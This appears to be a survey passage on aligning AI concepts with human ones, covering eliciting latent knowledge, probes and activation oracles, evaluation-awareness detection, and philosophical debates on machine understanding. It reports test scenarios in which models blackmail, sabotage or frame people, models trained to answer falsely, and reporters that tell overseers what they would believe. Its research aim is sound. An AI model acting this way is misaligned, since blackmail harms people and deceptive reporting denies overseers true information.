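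Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both, so an adult and a child may find it hard to agree on a fair division. But both may want equal shares, and so already have the same value and disagree only about how to apply it. An adult who filled both glasses to the same height would satisfy the child's rule, but would be using the trivial translation of "equal". Aligning concepts also need not strictly come first, since the successful method in the mazes inferred concepts and values at the same time.

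### What kinds of training carry over

Designers can state a language model's goal in words, but training may tie the model's behavior to a narrower concept than the one they meant. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in charge of a task in a fictional setting where it could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

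Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the tests cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained explicit reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this training. Another kind of training did equally well with 1/28 of the data. It used conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the model never practiced the behavior that the tests measured. This model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than models trained on the dilemmas that resembled the original tests.

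One explanation is that examples of good behavior fit many concepts, as two objects called "apple" do. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer could have learned not to coerce people, or only to avoid blackmail in stories about engineers. Giving reasons for the behavior rules out many of the narrower concepts. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but the quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. When the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

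The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none written to resemble the tests. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefits of such documents lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited number of situations and cannot rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. As with the two maps for the vault, a model that has learned the intended concept and one that has learned a good substitute may behave alike in every case anyone has tried.

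Some of their results suggest that the models had not fully adopted the intended concept. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can therefore learn a description of the character its designers want without fully applying it to itself.

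## Getting an AI to report what it knows in human terms

When an AI's behavior doesn't reveal which concept it has learned, people could try asking it. A replayed recording wouldn't fool the owner of the diamond if the AI truthfully answered "Is the diamond still in the vault?" But people can reliably train an AI only on answers they can check, and the owner most needs the truth when nobody can check the answer.

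### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named this problem and gave its best-known example. A vault protecting a diamond has so many sensors and machines that its owner needs an AI to run it. The AI contains a predictor, which uses recent camera footage and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate such videos, and the AI looks for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. Some of these actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, even though the video doesn't show it. Such information is the AI's latent knowledge.

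A reporter is an added component that takes in the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language, and returns an answer. The obvious way to train one is to use cases so simple that people are sure what happened. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
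- A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Can people check it? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief tapes a photo over the lens, leaving its edge visible, and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No |
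| A thief feeds the camera a flawless fake and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |

Only the last case distinguishes them, and people can't label it correctly. If some such cases get into the training data with the label "yes", the human simulator will even fit the data better.

Christiano and colleagues leave aside borderline cases, such as whether a diamond rebuilt atom by atom is still the same diamond. They ask only that the AI not give an answer it clearly knows to be worse than another. They have no formal definition of "know", but an AI that predicts the video correctly because it represents the theft is a clear example of one that knows about the theft.

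### The same problem in terms of concepts

In the terms used to define alignment, the task is to find a concept P_A in the AI's personal ontology that agrees as often as possible with U, the diamond actually being in the vault. Researchers who make up the example can use U to judge the result, but the training method can't.

The trouble comes from the labels, even though the owner's meaning is undisputed and the AI has the relevant information. The labels are based on the owner's personal concept, P_H. In every case that can be checked, P_H agrees both with U and with the trivial translation, which is the set of all situations in which the owner would believe that the diamond is there. The human simulator reports the trivial translation. Adding cameras reduces the number of situations that would fool the owner, but training still doesn't favor U in those that remain.

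The task as stated requires an accurate correspondence but does not require a robust one. Suppose the AI considers a million plans, of which 1,000 would keep the diamond safe. A reporter that approves all of these and wrongly approves one in a thousand of the others judges 99.9% of plans correctly, but 999 of the plans it approves, about half, are bad. An AI that searches for approved plans could therefore easily choose a bad one. Further training that rewards the AI for the reporter's approval could also change the AI until the internal state the reporter reads no longer tracks the diamond.

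### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that would work however the AI thinks. One person proposes a way of training the reporter, and another tries to describe a possible AI for which that method would fail. They reject the proposal if they find even one plausible failure.

One proposal is to penalize complex reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret what they see, while a direct translator only has to find a few human concepts in the predictor. But the penalty can favor the simulator when the predictor is very large. Suppose that simulating a person takes a billion parameters, and that translation takes 1% as many parameters as the predictor has. The translator is then simpler only if the predictor has fewer than 100 billion parameters. A predictor that models the world as fields and atoms might need an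 especially complex translator, which has to identify objects from their atoms before it can find a diamond.

Another proposal is to compare the reporter's answers across many cases. If two thefts are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible trace, a human simulator will report only the visible one, which should look suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that predicts which set of answers would look consistent to the people checking. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false but consistent story always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. Finding such a story might take a lot of computation, so answering honestly could take less. But the amount depends mostly on how people check, so for a large enough predictor, finding the story could still take less computation than translating what the predictor knows. They call this argument "very far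 from watertight", and Christiano put the chance that a method for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

### Models trained to answer falsely

Experiments can show which kind of reporter tends to result from training. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. One such mistake was to raise the first digit of a sum by one, so that with Bob in the prompt a model would accept 25 + 41 = 76 instead of 66.

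The team then trained linear probes on only Alice's easiest questions. These probes are very simple reporters that compute a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of the network. Since Alice answers truthfully, a probe could learn to track either the truth or what the model was about to say. The team could tell which it had learned by testing it on Bob's hardest questions.

The score was the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gets 0.5. On Bob's hard questions, the best method scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes trained to give Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. It therefore closed about 75% of the gap between those two. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it closed 89%. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later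 layers sometimes tracked the model's answer instead.

This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while saying something else, and that a simple reporter can find it. It is weaker evidence about the vault, because the wrong reporter in this experiment follows what the model says rather than what a human observer would believe. The models had also practiced giving correct answers as Alice, which may have helped keep the truth easy to find. The "hard" questions were only the hardest quarter of each set, such as sums with larger numbers. Mallen and colleagues knew all the answers, which they needed to score the probes.

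They also tested a consistency-based method, which looks for a direction in the network's activity along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. Truth meets this condition, but so do other things, including Bob's opinion. The method closed 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it learned from everyone's questions.

An alarm for abnormal activity may be easier to build than a reporter, although it doesn't give the right answer. The team used only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal activity, so the alarm required no examples of false answers. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of up to 0.95.

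### Models that read other models

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to take a model's activity and any question in English, and answer in words. They used about a million training examples with known answers, such as what instructions a model had received, whether a movie review was positive, or which words came just before or after.

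Such a reader has a shortcut like the human simulator's. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) points out that it may reconstruct the model's input text from the activity and answer from that text alone. A fair test therefore needs information that isn't in the text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, created such a test by training a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. On a set of 20 such models, Karvonen's oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of inspecting a model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle was given only their activity on a sentence containing a person's name. It recovered 35% of the facts from Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% from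 models with public weights, which got over 80% right when asked directly.

The oracles often guess wrong without any sign of doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training, mainly with questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. This raised the score on its own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is 0, but the improved oracles still frequently invent things. Repeating a question helps. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten answers agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time. Only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

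Agreement doesn't protect against a mistake that the oracle makes every time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle can learn such a mistake from training on a secretive model's activity. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. The secret words were ordinary ones like "leaf" and "moon", so a reporter can fail even when the concept is familiar and both networks represent it. If people couldn't check the knowledge themselves, they wouldn't notice that the oracle had left it out.

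All these oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to avoid this. One network describes an activity pattern *h* in words, and another tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training makes

‖*h* − *h*′‖²

as small as possible, where *h*′ is the rebuilt pattern. Since this doesn't reward a description for matching what people believe, it removes one reason to simulate them. The two networks could have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt patterns only slightly worse. The descriptions often contain invented details, and their general themes are more reliable.

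The team used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Nobody can check what the model believes, so they checked whether the signs became more or less common when they should. Signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, and pushing the model's activity toward a representation of being tested raised it. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether the method can reveal knowledge that people can't check. Its results can be used to compare situations, but not to decide whether the model suspected a test in any one transcript.

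The team also tested whether a description captured something the model used. When Claude was asked for a random odd number but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference between them to Claude's activity. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often.

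### Whether learning from human text makes this easier

Some researchers expect the problem to be mild for language models because the models learn from what people write. On this view, a model that can discuss diamonds and theft already has concepts close to human ones, so the direct translator should be short and training on easy questions should find it. The quirky models provide some support for this view, because probes tended to close more of the gap in the more capable ones, although the largest had only 12 billion parameters.

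Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may think mostly in human concepts, but consider it equally possible that the models do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, and that this will become more common as models surpass people. They imagine an AI that forecasts events from principles about whole societies, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It could still predict what people would say about those events, so a human simulator would be easy to build. A direct translator would be harder, because it would have to reconstruct individuals from principles that don't describe them.

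Even a model with perfectly human concepts could learn the wrong reporter. Human text contains people's mistakes as well as their concepts, and a model that predicts text well has to represent what a person with limited information would think. Training on text therefore makes the human simulator easier to learn too. Such training makes a good translation more likely to exist, but people still have to find a training method that favors the translation over the simulator.

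## Whether machines understand concepts

Even an AI that always reported truthfully whether the diamond was in the vault might not understand what a diamond is. People disagree about such cases partly because "understanding a concept" can mean several things. Take the concept of a haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Someone who understands it may be able to:

- apply it correctly, by telling haikus from other poems
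- relate it to other concepts as people do, for instance by placing it nearer to "sonnet" than to "receipt"
- refer with it to haikus and not to something else
- reason with it reliably, so that the rule they state is also the rule they follow when they write a haiku or correct someone else's

A person can have one of these abilities without another. Someone who can't tell birches from aspens may still refer to birches, and a pupil may recite the definition of a haiku without being able to write one.

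A machine with a very unfamiliar ontology could still apply its concepts correctly and reason with them reliably. An AI that recognized diamonds only by X-ray measurements might be as accurate as a jeweler, and AlphaZero wins games with chess concepts that have no human name. Such a machine's concepts would be related to each other differently from people's, which is what makes its ontology unfamiliar. Whether it could refer to diamonds depends on what reference requires, which is the main subject of the best-known arguments against machine understanding.

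### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which turn out to be excellent answers. Searle thought that this person understands no Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. He later put the argument in three premises:

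1. A program operates only on the form of symbols.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone is not enough to produce content.

It follows that running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Searle's story of the Chinese room is meant to show that manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for understanding. One reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the book and leave the room. The person would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. But someone who had memorized enough rules to answer any question in Chinese might have two separate sets of concepts, and we can't expect them to be able to report in English on the set used for Chinese. The person's ignorance is therefore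 weak evidence about whether the system understands Chinese, although this doesn't show that the system understands anything.

Another reply is that a computer could understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. Searle objected that the camera's signals would only be more symbols to the person in the room. He also pointed out that anyone who gives this reply abandons the view he was attacking, by admitting that understanding takes more than a program. He was right about that, but the concession matters little, because every working AI has connections to the world outside its program. People's writing shaped its training, and its answers affect what people do. Even if Searle's argument is sound, these connections might allow such a system to understand. The symbol grounding problem, which Harnad developed partly from the Chinese room, is the problem of which connections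 would be enough.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). In their version, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it eventually learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to cut the cable and answer in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful advice because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

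Their argument also has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model learns from form alone.
3. A learner that observes only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.

So a model that has learned only from form cannot have learned meaning.

The bear example has not held up as a prediction about behavior. Today's language models, which learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This suggests that a system can give good answers about a thing without ever having perceived it, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about meaning.

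In "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from how it relates to other concepts in the same mind, and that meaning doesn't have to be a relation to something outside language. Reference can't be the whole of meaning, because people understand the word "ghost" even if there are no ghosts. A model could learn these relations between concepts from text. To find out whether it has, we would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, since we can't tell from its training data or design.

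This is a good account of how a model could relate concepts and reason with them. It doesn't explain reference, because concepts of quite different things can be related in the same way, which was also a problem for Churchland's theory. Such coincidences are less likely in larger systems, but Putnam's reshuffling argument applies to systems of any size.

Many models no longer learn from form alone, because they also train on pictures. Bender and Koller's last premise then gives their conclusion less support. A learner that has both words and pictures can sometimes match them by their similarities alone, which the octopus can't do because it has never seen an island. The argument is therefore strongest against a model that has processed only text.

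### Borrowed reference and functions

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024) that even a model trained only on text might refer to things by borrowing reference from people. Most people know of Aristotle only through words. According to a theory that Saul Kripke and Putnam made popular, they still refer to him because they got the name from other speakers, in a chain that leads back to the man himself. A language model got the name from the same chain, so it might refer to him too. Twin Earth supports this argument, because if what goes on inside speakers doesn't settle what their words refer to, a lack of sensory experience need not prevent reference.

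Ants might happen to trace the word "Aristotle" in the sand, and a parrot might repeat it, without referring to anyone. The ants have no link to the chain of speakers who have used the name, but the parrot does. Reference therefore seems to require something more, perhaps an intention to use the word as others do, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. Borrowing reference also works only for concepts that some community already has, so it doesn't cover AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts.

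In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière offer an account of what could connect a network's vectors to the world, which could cover those concepts too. They draw on theories in which an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A state has this function if the system has it because carrying the information helped the system succeed. Learning to predict words mostly produces states whose function is to carry information about text. But when developers train a model on people's preferences and people prefer true answers, states can persist because they track the facts. They add that word prediction alone might achieve this in limited domains, and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

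Landau and Keren use Donald Davidson's "Swampman" to illustrate an odd consequence of theories that tie reference to a history of success. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a person. The copy talks and acts as the person would, but it has no history, so on some of these theories its thoughts are about nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts this for a newly formed Swampman, but thinks its states would acquire content as it learned from success and failure. If learning is enough, a trained network doesn't need an evolutionary past for its states to have content.

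Coelho Mollo and Millière's account faces a harder problem, which also arose in the vault example. People reward the answers they believe, so a state in the model could persist because it tracks what the raters think. The account shows how a model could come to refer to diamonds, but it doesn't show that any particular model refers to diamonds rather than to what people would call diamonds.

### Comparing models' concepts with people's

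If a concept's role matters to its meaning, it also matters how closely the relations among a model's concepts resemble those among people's. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) presented two models with sets of three everyday objects, drawn from a pool of 1,854, and asked which object was the odd one out. They asked each model 4.7 million of these questions, which people had already answered. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures.

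The team then described each object with 66 numbers, or dimensions, that best predicted the choices, separately for people and for each model. Many of these dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being food or an animal. Of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with some human dimension, compared with 42 of Gemini's. None of GPT-3.5's dimensions resembled the human ones for color and shape. In one case, people chose the odd one out by whether things were red, while GPT-3.5 chose by whether they were protective. Both models also made some finer distinctions than people did, such as having a separate dimension for vegetables.

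Apart from colors and shapes, a model can learn much of how people mentally organize objects from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the concepts models infer from descriptions share a structure that predicts human judgments. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that models based on language models best explained people's judgments of similarity.

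Text seems to convey some aspects of a concept better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had used before. Some scales measured how exciting or how easy to imagine something is, and others measured how much people experience it through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. The table shows the number of cases in which the team found no sign that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

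| What the scales measure | Scales | Cases, out of all pairs of model and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size, ease of imagining and so on | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Experience through the senses | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Experience through bodily movement | 5 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, which had trained on pictures, achieved all six successes on the senses and bodily movement. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, ratings of visual experience correlated with people's at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The two models differed in other ways too, but the improvement was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, which suggests that the pictures helped.

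### What different ways of asking reveal

The results depend a good deal on how researchers look for a model's concepts. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined models' embeddings instead of asking the models questions. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments, and more than 40 models, including versions of BERT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. When they grouped items with similar embeddings, the groups overlapped substantially with human categories, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", was only weakly related to how typical of the category people consider the item. For most models, the correlations were below 0.2.

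They also scored each way of grouping the items by adding two costs:

I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the center of its group).

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight items, it is 0 for a single group, 1 for two groups of four, and 3 if every item has its own group. Fewer groups reduce this part of the score but increase the distances. Groups based on the models' embeddings always scored better than human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models trade nuance for efficient compression.

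That conclusion is too strong. The score uses distances between embeddings, and the team formed the models' groups with a method that searches for groups in which those distances are small. These groups would therefore tend to score better than human categories even if the models understood those categories perfectly.

Asking a model questions can also give different results from measuring its vectors. Du and colleagues tried both with Qwen2-VL, an open model that handles pictures. Similarities based on its choices of the odd one out had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while those based on its vectors had a correlation of only 0.42. The weak match Shani and colleagues found for typical birds may therefore understate how closely the models' answers would match people's.

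The kind of question matters even for much newer models. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and had another model sort the answers into four kinds: sensations and actions, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. For each kind, they checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also did so from the model. The average correlation with people was 0.38 for the best model and 0.26 to 0.30 for the three named here. The estimated correlation between two groups of people is 0.97.

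The models gave too many verbal associations and too few feelings. The original nouns were German, so translation could explain part of the gap, but a second experiment with other words and categories had almost the same result (0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people). Larger models did not do reliably better.

The gap between models and people was much smaller when the questions were direct. When models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to emotion, color, morality and 11 other things, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level in the ratings and 32% in the free answers. So models can tell that a word has to do with emotion, but they bring emotion up less often than people do, or for different words.

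### Correct definitions and faulty use

A model can also state a rule and fail to follow it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why tests designed for people might miss this. A short test of a concept is enough for people if every mistaken rule that people follow in practice would fail it. For example, someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. But a model might follow a mistaken rule that people don't, which passes the test and still goes wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

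"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to classify examples of the concepts it had defined correctly, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

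In a separate test, a model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept, and the team later asked the model which one it had produced. The last column shows how often the model contradicted itself.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing | Wrong when editing | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
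| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

The paper doubles these rates for classifying and for self-contradiction, so that 1 represents guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique posted online, objects that the doubling makes the failures look worse. The critique also halves the rates for producing and editing, although the paper doubled only the classification rates when comparing the three tasks.

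The critique's better objection is that the study has no human comparison group. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a short test may not be enough to show that a person understands a concept either. Without human results, the study shows that these models often misapplied concepts they could define, but not that they did so more than people would. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates may no longer be typical.

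### A different concept or no stable concept

A difference between a machine's concepts and human ones is weak evidence that the machine doesn't understand. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision responded to color concepts much as sighted people do, and almost everyone would agree that a blind gardener understands what a flower is. A zoologist's concept of a fish differs from most people's because the zoologist knows more. But a machine that keeps misapplying a concept might lack a stable one, and we could excuse any failure by calling it a different ontology.

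Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking whether the machine's disagreements with people follow a rule that carries over from one task to another. Suppose a model sorts 100 poems into haikus and other poems, then sorts them again after researchers reword the question. Each time, it disagrees with experts about 20 poems. The two sets of 20 will share about four poems (20 × 20/100) if the disagreements are random slips, and nearly all 20 if the model is following a different rule.

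A large overlap wouldn't be conclusive, since some poems may simply be hard to judge. Researchers would also have to work out the model's rule and use it to predict what the model does in other tasks. Suppose the model seems to count "fire" as two syllables, while the experts count it as one. When the model writes haikus, its lines containing "fire" should be one syllable too short by the experts' count. When it edits a correct haiku containing "fire", it should remove a syllable. If these predictions come true, the model has a slightly different concept and reasons with it reliably. If no rule predicts its answers better than assuming that it uses the human concept and makes random mistakes, we have no reason to think it has a concept of its own.

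This test can't exclude a rule that nobody has thought of. For concepts that people can't put into words, researchers could train a program to predict the model's classifications, then check whether the program also predicts which poems the model will write.

Studies contain hints of both cases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made mistakes at about the same rate when producing examples, but GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in only 2%, so DeepSeek-R1's mistakes look more like the result of a different rule. The comparison is rough because the models had to meet extra conditions when producing examples and might have failed on those.

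The 21 models in the 2026 study resembled each other much more than they resembled people, which random errors would not explain. They may share a way of relating abstract concepts that differs from people's. But they may also share answering habits acquired late in training, since versions that had not gone through that stage were moderately closer to people.
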